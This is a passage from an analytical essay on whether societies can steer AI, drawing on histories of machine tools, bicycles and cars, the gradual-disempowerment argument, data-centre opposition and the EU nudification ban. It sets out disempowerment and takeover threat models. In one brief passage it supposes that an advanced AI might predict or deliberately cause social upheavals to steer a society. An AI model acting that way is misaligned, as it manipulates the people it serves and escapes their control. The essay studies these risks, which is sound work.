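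In the essay, Noble argued that how a machine was used in the factory depended on struggles between managers and workers there as well as on its design. He described a weapons factory at Kongsberg in Norway where operators of numerically controlled machines edited the programs themselves, changing the order of the cuts as they saw fit. American managers usually tried to reserve editing for programmers. The Norwegian machinists therefore had much of the control that Noble associated with record-playback, even though they were using numerical control.

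### What critics said about Noble

*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary from the Society for the History of Technology, describes the reception of *Forces of Production* as polarised. Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic, and Bill Leslie praised its account of MIT. David Brody, a historian of steelworkers who shared Noble's interest in workers' control, attacked the book in *Science* as dogmatic and saw a gap between the aims of the military and those of corporate industry. Brody's point matters because an Air Force officer who wants precise wings and a manager who wants obedient machinists may choose the same machine for unrelated reasons. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected basic chronology and passed over economic explanations in favour of social and political ones.

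Pinch and Bijker praised Noble's study of machine tools because he explained the technology that failed in the same way as the one that succeeded.

The most concrete challenge came in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. B. Kuttner, who ran a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, argued that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it beat both hand work and special-purpose machines for batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner cited a trade association's estimate that about 90 percent of the machines were in "job shops", which make parts to order, and noted that most of these shops had fewer than fifty employees. An experienced machinist usually ran the equipment and now planned the cutting as well as carrying it out, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling. The aerospace plants that Noble studied did separate programming from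 cutting, but Kuttner considered them untypical.

The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book favourably, replied with figures from a 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist*. Plants with more than a hundred employees contained 60 percent of the country's numerically controlled machines, so Kuttner's 90 percent could not refer to small firms alone. Fallows wrote that companies had at first bought the machines only when the Air Force subsidised them, but that prices had fallen and small shops were increasing their share. He shared part of Kuttner's objection, because although he found Noble's history of the technology impressive, he was not persuaded by the suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills and oppresses workers.

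Another figure from the same survey supports Kuttner. Plants with more than a hundred employees also held 60 percent of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Whatever had kept small firms out in the 1950s no longer kept them out. Kuttner made a living from this equipment and had reason to like it, but many owners of small workshops bought it without an Air Force contract to cover their costs.

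This does not refute Noble. He was writing mainly about the choice made in the 1950s, and the machines that small firms bought in the 1980s were cheap partly because of what the government, and then the firms that followed it, had spent on them. No one spent comparable sums on record-playback. Noble conceded that it had technical shortcomings at first. One clear shortcoming is that a machinist has to make the first copy by hand, which is very hard for some of the curved surfaces in an aircraft. But engineers solved many early problems in numerical control, given money and time, and they might have solved some of these. Noble concluded that existing technologies have rarely faced a strict test against their rivals, so their survival is poor evidence that they were the best available.

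### How far the cases reach

In both histories, more than one design was viable, and which one became standard depended on whose problems counted. Sporting cyclists and women wanted different bicycles, and the Air Force wanted a different machine tool from the one a small workshop could have afforded in 1955. Klein and Kleinman say more generally that the technical facts leave room for several designs, so whichever one emerges "could have been different". At least for these machines, this refutes nomological determinism as Bimber defined it.

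It is harder to say how common such cases are. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker could cite only a few such studies, including work on French electric vehicles, a cotton-spinning machine and six cases by Bijker and two colleagues. Researchers have added many more since, but they usually choose technologies that people fought over, because disputes leave letters, patents and angry reviews. This sample will overstate how often the outcome was open. Barnett and colleagues have the opposite problem, since they draw on inventions that succeeded. Pinch and Bijker modestly described their model as mainly a way of bringing out the relevant features of a case.

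The studies also mostly follow one artefact at a time over a decade or two, and an outcome that looks open at that scale may look less open over a century and across many competing countries. Pinch and Bijker compare only designs of bicycle. If the high-wheeler had lasted another thirty years, or manufacturers had settled on spring frames, people would still have had cheap personal transport that needed no horse. Record-playback and numerical control are both ways to automate metal cutting, and computer control of machine tools later became standard in Britain too, despite the four abandoned projects. Neither history contains much evidence that a different design would have led to a different long-run outcome.

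However, the choice between the two systems mattered much more for whether machinists would keep authority over their work than for whether factories would automate. The disempowerment argument is about authority, and companies can use AI heavily in ways that leave people with very different amounts of it. Noble's history and the Norwegian factory are good evidence that neither the decision to automate nor the choice of machine determines who is in charge.

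Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a person was always in charge. Record-playback needed a machinist and numerical control needed a programmer, so the dispute was over which people would direct the machine. No engineer of the 1950s could offer a manager a system that needed neither. If AI can write the program, correct it and decide which parts to make, managers would have that option, and the machinists of Kongsberg would no longer have the leverage they gained from knowing things the programmers didn't.

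If, as Noble argued, managers will pay extra for control over their workers, they may replace those workers with AI even before it is cheaper, which would speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the same managers might be reluctant to hand their own decisions to a machine, which would slow the process at the top. How long they could keep making those decisions themselves would depend on how much it cost them. Noble's managers were partly protected from such costs because the Air Force paid much of the bill for an expensive technology and shielded its contractors from rivals who might have used a cheaper one. A manager who keeps people in charge today at the expense of the company's own profits would not have that protection.

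## What do critics say the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences applies the research on how societies shape technology to gradual disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that people would react to a slow loss of control, sometimes violently, and that forecasters leave these reactions out. He focuses on two forecasts, Kulveit and colleagues' argument and an earlier scenario from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

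Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Her example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER", named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for a basic income, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments, busy with their own emergencies, fail to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Institutions collapse in this scenario,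 whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine them continuing to work but no longer serving people.

### Jedlička's objections

Jedlička objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and no negative feedback, which would limit the damage. Companies that profit from AI lobby for more of it, for example, but voters who dislike the result never force politicians to restrain it. He also thinks both scenarios reduce people to onlookers and leave out conflict. He blames this partly on their method, which traces how the economy, the state and culture affect one another and is poorly suited to showing groups with different aims fighting each other. Finally, he says forecasters assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent".

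His clearest target is a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves without interruption. They acknowledge that it assumes no outside disturbance except limited resources. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers another example, a step-by-step version of Kulveit and colleagues' economic scenario in which capable AI comes into widespread use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Chin's steps include no voting, strikes or riots, although Chin presents them as only one possible path and recommends managing AI's integration into society along the way.

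The objections fit the two main scenarios less well. Kasirzadeh includes riots, wars and a world economy split between a US-led bloc and a China-centred one. She mentions local recoveries and asks how anyone could detect the point at which negative feedback stops containing the damage. She also describes citizens who resist surveillance, though their governments respond with more of it. But resistance never improves anything in her scenario, and the riots, which start after the blackouts, add to the chaos. Jedlička could fairly ask why nobody resists successfully earlier, but Kasirzadeh offers the scenario as a thought experiment about how harms might combine, so it need not be the most likely future.

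Kulveit and colleagues write largely about negative feedback, since the votes, strikes and revolts they expect AI to weaken are all examples of it. They also describe "cultural antibodies", the wariness societies slowly developed towards spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They worry that AI will produce new dangers faster than people can learn to recognise them.

The disagreement is therefore about whether negative feedback would last long enough to matter. Jedlička has a good point, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution only briefly. They suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it exerts any pressure. They say little about the years before any state can do that, when people who have lost their jobs can still vote, strike and riot.

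### How public reactions might redirect AI

Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms, or recurring processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads and what it does. One is interpretation. People act on what they believe is happening, so a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the reaction to layoffs will depend less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public blames. Theories and forecasts can also help bring about what they describe, which sociologists call performativity.

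Beliefs change little until organisations act on them. Jedlička's example is Marx, whose analysis of industrial society gave political movements a programme and their opponents something to organise against. He imagines a similar division over AI between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or businesses depend on its expansion, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He expects many of the displaced to be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

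Jedlička also expects AI to divide people through their private lives. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and treated them as a source of security while their mothers were away. People who become attached to such machines might defend them politically. Others might feel that the machines limit their freedom and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance. The study is reasonable evidence that children can bond with robots, but it is not evidence of how they will vote as adults, so the link to politics is his speculation.

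The remaining mechanisms are early technical and political choices that become hard to reverse, and differences between national institutions. Jedlička thinks any of these mechanisms could redirect a gradual trend.

Jedlička calls the most dramatic case a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, or starts to improve itself so quickly that life afterwards becomes unpredictable. Jedlička defines a social singularity as a social discontinuity caused by the expectation that this point is approaching, in which society behaves as if the change had already begun or treats it as inevitable. The response has to be powerful enough, and sufficiently built into institutions, to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and delayed regulation don't qualify by themselves. A social singularity could therefore happen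 before the technological one, or even prevent it.

Jedlička's concept of a social singularity is useful because it separates two events that most forecasters treat as one, but it is hard to apply. He does not say how large a change of direction has to be, so two observers could disagree about whether the same new law showed that a social singularity had occurred. The definition also requires people to be reacting to what they expect AI to become, so someone who opposes AI because of their current electricity bill would not count.

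### What organised resistance has achieved

Jedlička's historical evidence begins with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing riots of the early 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that the direct effects of such episodes were often short-lived, as they were for the Luddites. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops to the affected districts, and the textile industry continued to mechanise.

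The Swing rioters did better, although the courts hanged nineteen of them and transported hundreds to Australia. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the riots Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return in anything like their former numbers. One reason is that many farmers did not much want them back. Labour was cheap in the southern counties, so the machines saved little money, and they took away the winter work that kept labourers off poor relief. This suggests that the results of resistance last longer when the other side loses little by giving way. If AI turns out to be as profitable as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the precedent is not encouraging.

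Screenwriters in the United States obtained more formal protection after the Writers Guild of America struck for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Fortune (2023) reported that the resulting agreement required studios to tell writers when material they received was wholly or partly AI-generated. Studios could not credit AI as a writer, and AI text could not serve as source material or count as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers their pay and credit.

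The protections have survived one renegotiation. In April 2026 members ratified a new contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGAE's *Press Room* (2026), the news page of the guild's eastern branch. The contract keeps all the 2023 protections until 1 May 2030, according to the guild's summary, WGA (2026). Companies must also notify the guild if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment, but it has no right to refuse the licence.

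These rules govern how studios may use AI, but they do not guarantee that studios will need as many writers. The WGA reports that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs, though it does not attribute the contraction to AI. The writers won because studios could not make new programmes for long without them. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept that the strike succeeded and still predict that a similar one would fail once AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much.

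Opponents of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have leverage that does not depend on their labour, because a town can refuse a building permit. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that this matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025, and that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 to 833 in a single quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) estimated that $64 billion in investment was halted in the third quarter of 2026.

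Voters have sided with opponents of data centres. By 4 November 2026 they had chosen tighter control in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) described anger that crossed party lines. In California alone, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, pauses or bans between June and late October, according to Ortiz's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). New York has paused construction of very large data centres statewide, but in August governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to copy it, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

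The effect on the total supply of computing power looks much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* estimates that bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts that the industry expected to bring online in 2027. This is compatible with the larger figures because Data Center Watch counts every kind of local opposition, while Tom's Hardware counts only formal bans. Many bans also apply where no developer has yet proposed anything. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments acting in advance to give themselves time to write rules. Data Center Watch sells some of its reports on political risk, so it has an interest in the risk looking large. A project that one county delays may also reappear in another.

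Most of the restrictions are also temporary. Greenwood reported that in November the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause, but only until 30 June 2027. She lists the main objections to data centres as electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. These are complaints about present problems, so the movement does not fit Jedlička's definition of a social singularity well, even though it is the largest organised resistance to the AI industry so far. A ban on data centres also does not keep people in charge of anything else, since a city can refuse to host one and still replace its planning officers with software that runs in another state.

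The campaigns show that a large public can notice a harm from AI and organise against it within a year or so, even when wealthy companies are on the other side. That is some evidence against the picture of a passive society. But data centres are visible and have a location where people can protest, unlike the slow transfer of purchasing decisions from managers to software.

### Would people notice and act together?

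Kulveit and colleagues themselves ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer that they might not. Companies that gain from replacing people would spend their profits on influencing the state and public opinion, which people would need in order to protect themselves. AI might also give states much greater influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

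*Gradual Disempowerment* cites the tobacco industry as a precedent for this kind of corporate influence. The industry spent decades and a great deal of money shaping both law and public attitudes to smoking. The example supports the paper's argument that a rich industry can delay regulation for a long time. It also supports Jedlička, because doctors, campaigners and courts eventually won, and many governments now tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors. But tobacco's opponents had decades to win, and cigarettes could not take over their jobs in the meantime. To win in the same way against AI, people would need to succeed before AI replaced them in the positions that let them oppose it.

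The countermeasures that Kulveit and colleagues propose require an active public, so it is unfair to say that they think people can do nothing. Besides the taxes and limits on AI autonomy, they want faster and more representative democratic procedures, cultural norms that favour human agency, laws that people can understand without a machine's help, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. But they describe the drift and the remedies in separate parts of their paper, and they don't explain who would campaign for the remedies, who would oppose them, or how that struggle would alter the drift. Jedlička's account of loyalists and radicals is a rough first attempt to explain this.

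### Will countries follow different paths?

Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different governments. The European Union has binding rules on AI, strong employment rights and extensive social security, which he thinks may help it absorb job losses without serious unrest. China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI and what the public hears about it. The United States has relied mainly on voluntary risk management and a policy of encouraging innovation. These differences grew out of separate histories, and Jedlička doubts that governments will agree on one standard.

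This is a reasonable objection to the word "global", at least for the early stages. But differences between countries reduce the danger only if the cautious ones can stay cautious. Kulveit and colleagues did consider such differences, and they fear that cautious countries would lose power to the rest. In Kasirzadeh's account, smaller countries face harsher pressure, because they must join one of the two blocs or accept economic isolation.

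The Chinese case also shows that a government can control AI without its people controlling it. The Communist Party might limit automation to prevent mass unemployment while using AI to watch citizens and manage public debate. People there might keep their jobs but lose much of their remaining influence over the state. A country can therefore take a different approach to AI from America's and still disempower its people, perhaps sooner than America would.

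### Do more possible futures mean less risk?

Jedlička concludes that a smooth slide into disempowerment is less plausible than a future with several turning points. This is probably right, but the same is true of almost any detailed forecast, including one about loyalists and radicals. It doesn't follow that people are less likely to lose control. To get the total risk, a forecaster has to multiply the probability of each possible path by the chance that it ends in disempowerment, then add up the results.

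Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives smooth disempowerment a 40% chance and considers every other future safe. After reading Jedlička, the forecaster moves 30 of those 40 points to futures with serious social conflict over AI. The total risk falls to 20% if people regain control in two thirds of the conflicts, and to 30% if they succeed in only one third. If the prospect of conflict also makes some of the futures the forecaster considered safe dangerous, the total risk could exceed 40%.

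Jedlička himself describes conflicts that would end badly. A government that suppresses an uprising may emerge stronger and delay change for decades, or settle its society's course permanently. Rivalry between the United States and China could end in war. He adds in a note that a sufficiently advanced AI might learn to predict social upheavals, or cause them in order to steer a society. Expecting a singularity could also make governments hurry towards it, since his definition covers any reaction strong enough to change AI's course, including speeding it up. A state that used automated police to defeat a revolt would remove one of the main human checks on its power much faster than the gradual process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

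He uses history to illustrate recurring patterns and does not claim that AI will repeat them. He accepts that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that the world could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from the cases that turned out well. Societies have often corrected the harm done by earlier technologies, but they might not be able to do so with a technology that outthinks them.

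His largest concession is that the mechanisms are not yet a method for building scenarios. He doesn't specify when resentment becomes an organised movement, when a movement becomes strong enough to change policy, or which mechanism prevails when two have opposing effects. He suggests that future research compare scenarios and state the conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive. Without those conditions, nobody can say whether an effective revolt is more likely than a failed one, or whether it would come while employers and governments still depended on the people revolting.

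## Have the meanings and uses of AI systems settled?

People who might resist or welcome AI do not yet agree on what it is. In SCOT's terms, AI still has interpretive flexibility, and only a few of its uses have reached closure. *From tools to thieves* (2025) gives a rough measure of the disagreement by sorting the metaphors that people chose for AI into 20 main groups. The most common were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain that can reason (10%) and a powerful search engine (9%). Some people compared it to a child that still has to learn (4%) or a professor who always has the answer (3%). The 57 people who called it a thief made up only 0.5% of the sample, which therefore had more than 10,000 people, so the spread is unlikely to be chance. Metaphors are a weak guide to behaviour, though, because someone who calls AI a brain may use it only to correct spelling.

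Differences in use are more telling. Many workers treat AI as a tool that they direct and check. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes workers who must judge when an output is good enough to reuse, when to pass a problem to someone else and when to go back to other sources. It also cites field research in customer support, where AI raised productivity on average but helped novices much more than highly experienced staff, for whom it was almost superfluous. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) examines similar judgements by university students, who decide whether to accept, modify, verify, limit or avoid AI's help.

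Some employers use the same systems to replace staff. Translators got less work after ChatGPT appeared, and some of the new offers were for correcting machine translations at lower pay. Other people treat AI as a companion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for a time to paying customers. Firms that build products on another company's model treat AI as infrastructure, much like electricity, and their customers may never learn which model they are using.

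The people who make AI also judge it differently from the people who use it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a 1994 case study by Wanda Orlikowski and Debra Gash, which found that technologists tended to assess a new system by technical measures alone, while users thought about how it fitted their existing work. An AI company and its customer can therefore disagree about whether a product works, as the makers and riders of high-wheeled bicycles did.

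### Does "AI" name one thing?

The linguist Emily Bender would object that there is no single thing to settle. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender says it was a marketing term even then, because McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to tie together problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons, and to distance their work from a rival field, cybernetics. People now apply the term to software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, transcribes speech, matches photographs of faces or generates text.

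Bender thinks the shared name does harm because it makes many separate systems look like one flexible mind and lets a company that sells, say, software to identify criminals from their faces gain credibility from fluent chatbots. She argues that the chat interface adds to the illusion. People understand language by imagining what its author meant, and they do this automatically, even when there is no author, so a program that takes turns and calls itself "I" seems to have a mind. The effect was already visible in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

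Bender is right about the word, and her argument is a good reason to study closure one use at a time. The use of face recognition in policing could settle long before the use of AI in schools does. But she goes too far in describing all these systems as separate and purpose-built. A single large language model can translate, write software, draft a contract and hold a conversation, and companies sell the same model for all of these. Whether it can do these tasks doesn't depend on whether its fluency misleads people about its inner life.

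Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment argument also does not need AI to be one technology. It requires only that institutions stop depending on human labour and thought, which many unrelated systems could bring about as well as one. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest proposes a definition that suits this argument better. She treats AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour. Her definition includes the abacus and the alarm clock, which took over from people paid to wake others. In her terms, the relationship can displace human thinking, which is harmful, enhance it, which is beneficial, or replace it, which is neutral. Like the disempowerment argument, her definition focuses on the arrangement around the machine rather than the machine itself.

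### What could settle a use

Default settings are probably the least noticed route to closure. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) describes how AI systems lead people to assume different relationships with them, such as that of an assistant or a therapist. If office software opens with a draft that the user must edit, people will learn to treat AI as a junior colleague, but if it opens with a button that sends the reply, they will learn to treat it differently. Lawmakers can change defaults too. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are not human, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This rule prevents chatbots from passing as people, but users can still be attached to a companion they know is artificial.

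Large buyers can also settle a design, as the US Air Force did for machine tools. A health service could buy only diagnostic software that requires a doctor's approval, and suppliers might then build the approval step into the version they sell to everyone.

Technical standards serve a similar purpose when a law is vague. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and standards are meant to specify how much checking is enough. Because the standards are late, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, which include employment, education and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports. Until then employers will establish their own habits, and later standards may just describe those habits.

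Courts can settle a system's meaning by deciding which legal category it belongs to. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score while the bank made the decision. The court rejected this defence and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

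### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU's ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs is the clearest recent attempt to close off a use of AI by law. These apps became popular in 2017, according to *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026). The ban followed worldwide outrage in 2026 over sexualised images made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok (*EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, Brussels Signal, 2026).

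The sites' customers saw the software as a product with a menu of poses, while the people in the photographs, mostly women, saw it as abuse. These women had no say in the software's design, but some of those affected sat in parliament. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adopted the victims' view, describing such images in its recitals as sexual violence.

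The regulation bans a use of AI systems but not the technical ability behind it. In the EU, nobody may sell or run an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. Users break the law only if they use a system for this purpose. Cartoons, medical images and virtual clothes-fitting remain legal, and under the recitals developers may still build systems technically capable of producing the banned images. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

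The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can fine violators up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services.

On the morning the EU's ban on AI nudifiers began, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce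 the ban.

One day is too short to judge a law, and testing compliance is difficult. To avoid harming anyone, Mantzarlis's team uploaded a photorealistic image of an invented woman or man. None of the ten sites rejected it on content grounds, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable people, so a site that undresses an invented person has not necessarily broken it. Most of the sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent. That seems unlikely to satisfy the regulation, which calls for a reliable way to show that the person depicted agreed.

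So the EU has settled what the apps mean in law but has not yet changed what people do with them. This was also an easy case, because few people would defend the apps in public and no country will fall behind its rivals without them. European governments lose little by giving them up, like the farmers who did not much want their threshing machines back. A ban on letting software dismiss employees would meet far stronger opposition.

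### Why AI is harder to settle than a bicycle

Unlike a diamond-frame bicycle, which can't quickly be turned into a high-wheeler, an AI model can serve many purposes at once, so a society may rule out one use while the same model remains on sale for others. The EU therefore had to base its ban on purposes and safeguards, because a ban on the technical ability would also have covered ordinary image editors.

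Suppliers can also change a model after customers have adopted it. An update may make a system more cautious, or let it take actions it could previously only suggest. A school that approved last year's version may now have a different product under the same name. Updates can help with closure, because the EU expects providers to correct misuse once they learn of it, but suppliers keep much of the power to reopen a settled use.

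No supplier has that power over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. At least two of the nudification sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases with open weights. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports a watchdog's finding that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, would undress a woman when plainly asked.

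Campaigners disagree about who should be responsible for this. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that monitors automated systems, argued before the law passed that open-source developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others bypass them. The final text is closer to AlgorithmWatch's position, because its standard for corrective measures is what is reasonable given how a system was released. Closure is still possible because regulators can pursue the websites, payment companies and app stores that bring a modified model to the public, but it depends on continual enforcement.

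### Something that advises, or something that decides

Of these disputes, the one that matters most for disempowerment is whether AI settles into advising human decision-makers or making decisions itself. Most of the others could end either way without much effect on who runs society. If AI settles as an adviser, institutions will still need people with judgement, and those people will keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control. The view of AI as a "normal technology" relies on this outcome. AI agents that shop or send messages for consumers are a small step towards AI that makes the decisions.

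*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a plan written by one AI agent can end up structuring everyone's task, and another agent's critique can become the criterion for a decision. A manager may then choose freely, but only between two options that software has selected. Similarly, an official who reads summaries instead of the documents can't notice what the summaries left out.

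Some governments are openly moving towards letting software make decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders. His aim was to prevent corruption, not to keep up with competitors. Bender objects that if these decisions are mechanical, officials could automate them fully, and if they need judgement, which she thinks far more likely, elected officials are avoiding a duty. Her objection is sound, but a minister who can't take bribes may still be popular. This is one announcement by one small state, though, so it is weak evidence of what most governments will do.

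The movement is less dramatic in ordinary work. The workers and students described above still judge what AI gives them. Translators who correct machine output also make the final decisions about the text, but they now check it instead of writing it, and they earn less. A client who wants to save more money can drop the check. Bender also cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people, such as safety drivers or technicians, who take the blame for an automated system's failures and so protect the organisation that deployed it. A company might keep a person nominally in charge for this protection alone.

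A use of AI has settled as advice when the people responsible have the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the system, and employers, insurers and courts all assume that they will do so when necessary. It has settled as decision-making when outputs take effect without review and the organisation no longer employs anyone who could do the job without them. By this standard, few important uses have settled yet. The number of tasks people hand to AI does not show which arrangement is becoming standard, because someone may still reject a fully delegated draft. A low rate of overruling is also ambiguous, since the system may be right. An employer or regulator could test the reviewers by adding deliberately bad recommendations to the queue and recording how many they catch.

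## Can users limit disempowerment by adapting or refusing AI?

Users help decide what a technology is for, along with its makers and large buyers. They can use it in ways its makers never planned or refuse to use it, and either choice can change what companies sell. If the same is true of AI, ordinary people might keep some control over it without waiting for legislatures to act.

### Farmers and the "devil wagon"

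Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, applied SCOT to people who used a machine after its design had settled, with the car in the rural United States as their case. Most of the first cars farm families saw belonged to rich city people out for a drive. The cars frightened horses and killed chickens, and farm women complained that it had become dangerous to drive a buggy. Farmers called the car the "devil wagon". Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned it, and Vermont required someone to walk ahead of it with a red flag. Some farmers stoned motorists or shot at them. In 1909, farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars.

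This resistance lasted nearly a decade and then collapsed. Manufacturers were running out of wealthy city customers, so they began to make cheaper cars for country roads. Ford's Model T, which appeared in late 1908, sat high off the ground and was easy to repair. Farm newspapers that had criticised the car started to promote it. By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households.

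The resisters therefore got a car that suited them better, but they did not keep cars out. They had also feared that cars would ruin village shops, one-room schools and local churches. Kline and Pinch report that this objection disappeared because the countryside changed just as they had feared. People can stop complaining about a change because it is complete, so if they stopped objecting to AI, that would not prove that their early worries were mistaken.

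Farmers also found new uses for the car. In 1903 George Schmidt of Kansas advised readers of a farm newspaper to prop up the back axle, run a belt around one wheel and use the engine to drive a corn sheller, a saw or a pump. Others powered washing machines this way. One farmer in Maine used his car for so many jobs that tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery.

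Six of the seven carmakers that answered a 1906 survey firmly opposed using cars as engines, mainly because it could damage the engine or gears. Smaller firms saw a market, and Kline and Pinch counted 22 that sold kits for turning a car into a tractor. Most of these firms appeared in 1917, when the war had made labour and horses scarce. Ford had enjoyed the publicity from farmers' inventions, but it lost interest in conversions once it had its own tractor and truck to sell. It told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they altered its cars, and that owners who did so would void their warranties. By the early 1950s farmers had stopped using cars as engines and instead bought tractors and pickup trucks, which manufacturers had developed partly in response to how farmers had adapted their cars.

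Farmers influenced the range of machines on sale, but manufacturers then regained control through contracts, warranties and better products. Users did not share this influence equally, since nearly everyone who converted a car was a man. Cars let farm women travel further, but one Ohio woman who used the car to expand her egg business still did all the housework.

In *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, Kline (2002) found a similar pattern in the government's campaign to electrify farms before the Second World War. Many families opposed electricity, bought fewer appliances than officials wanted, or used them in unapproved ways. This "transformative resistance" helped shape the technology.

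One weakness of the comparison is that farmers owned their cars and could take them apart, whereas only people who run open-weight models have that freedom with AI.

The more important difficulty is that adapting a technology means using it more. Farmers who found new uses for the car came to depend on it for those uses. The same is likely to happen to people who find new uses for a chatbot, unless they also decide which jobs it should not do.

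### How people let a technology in or keep it out

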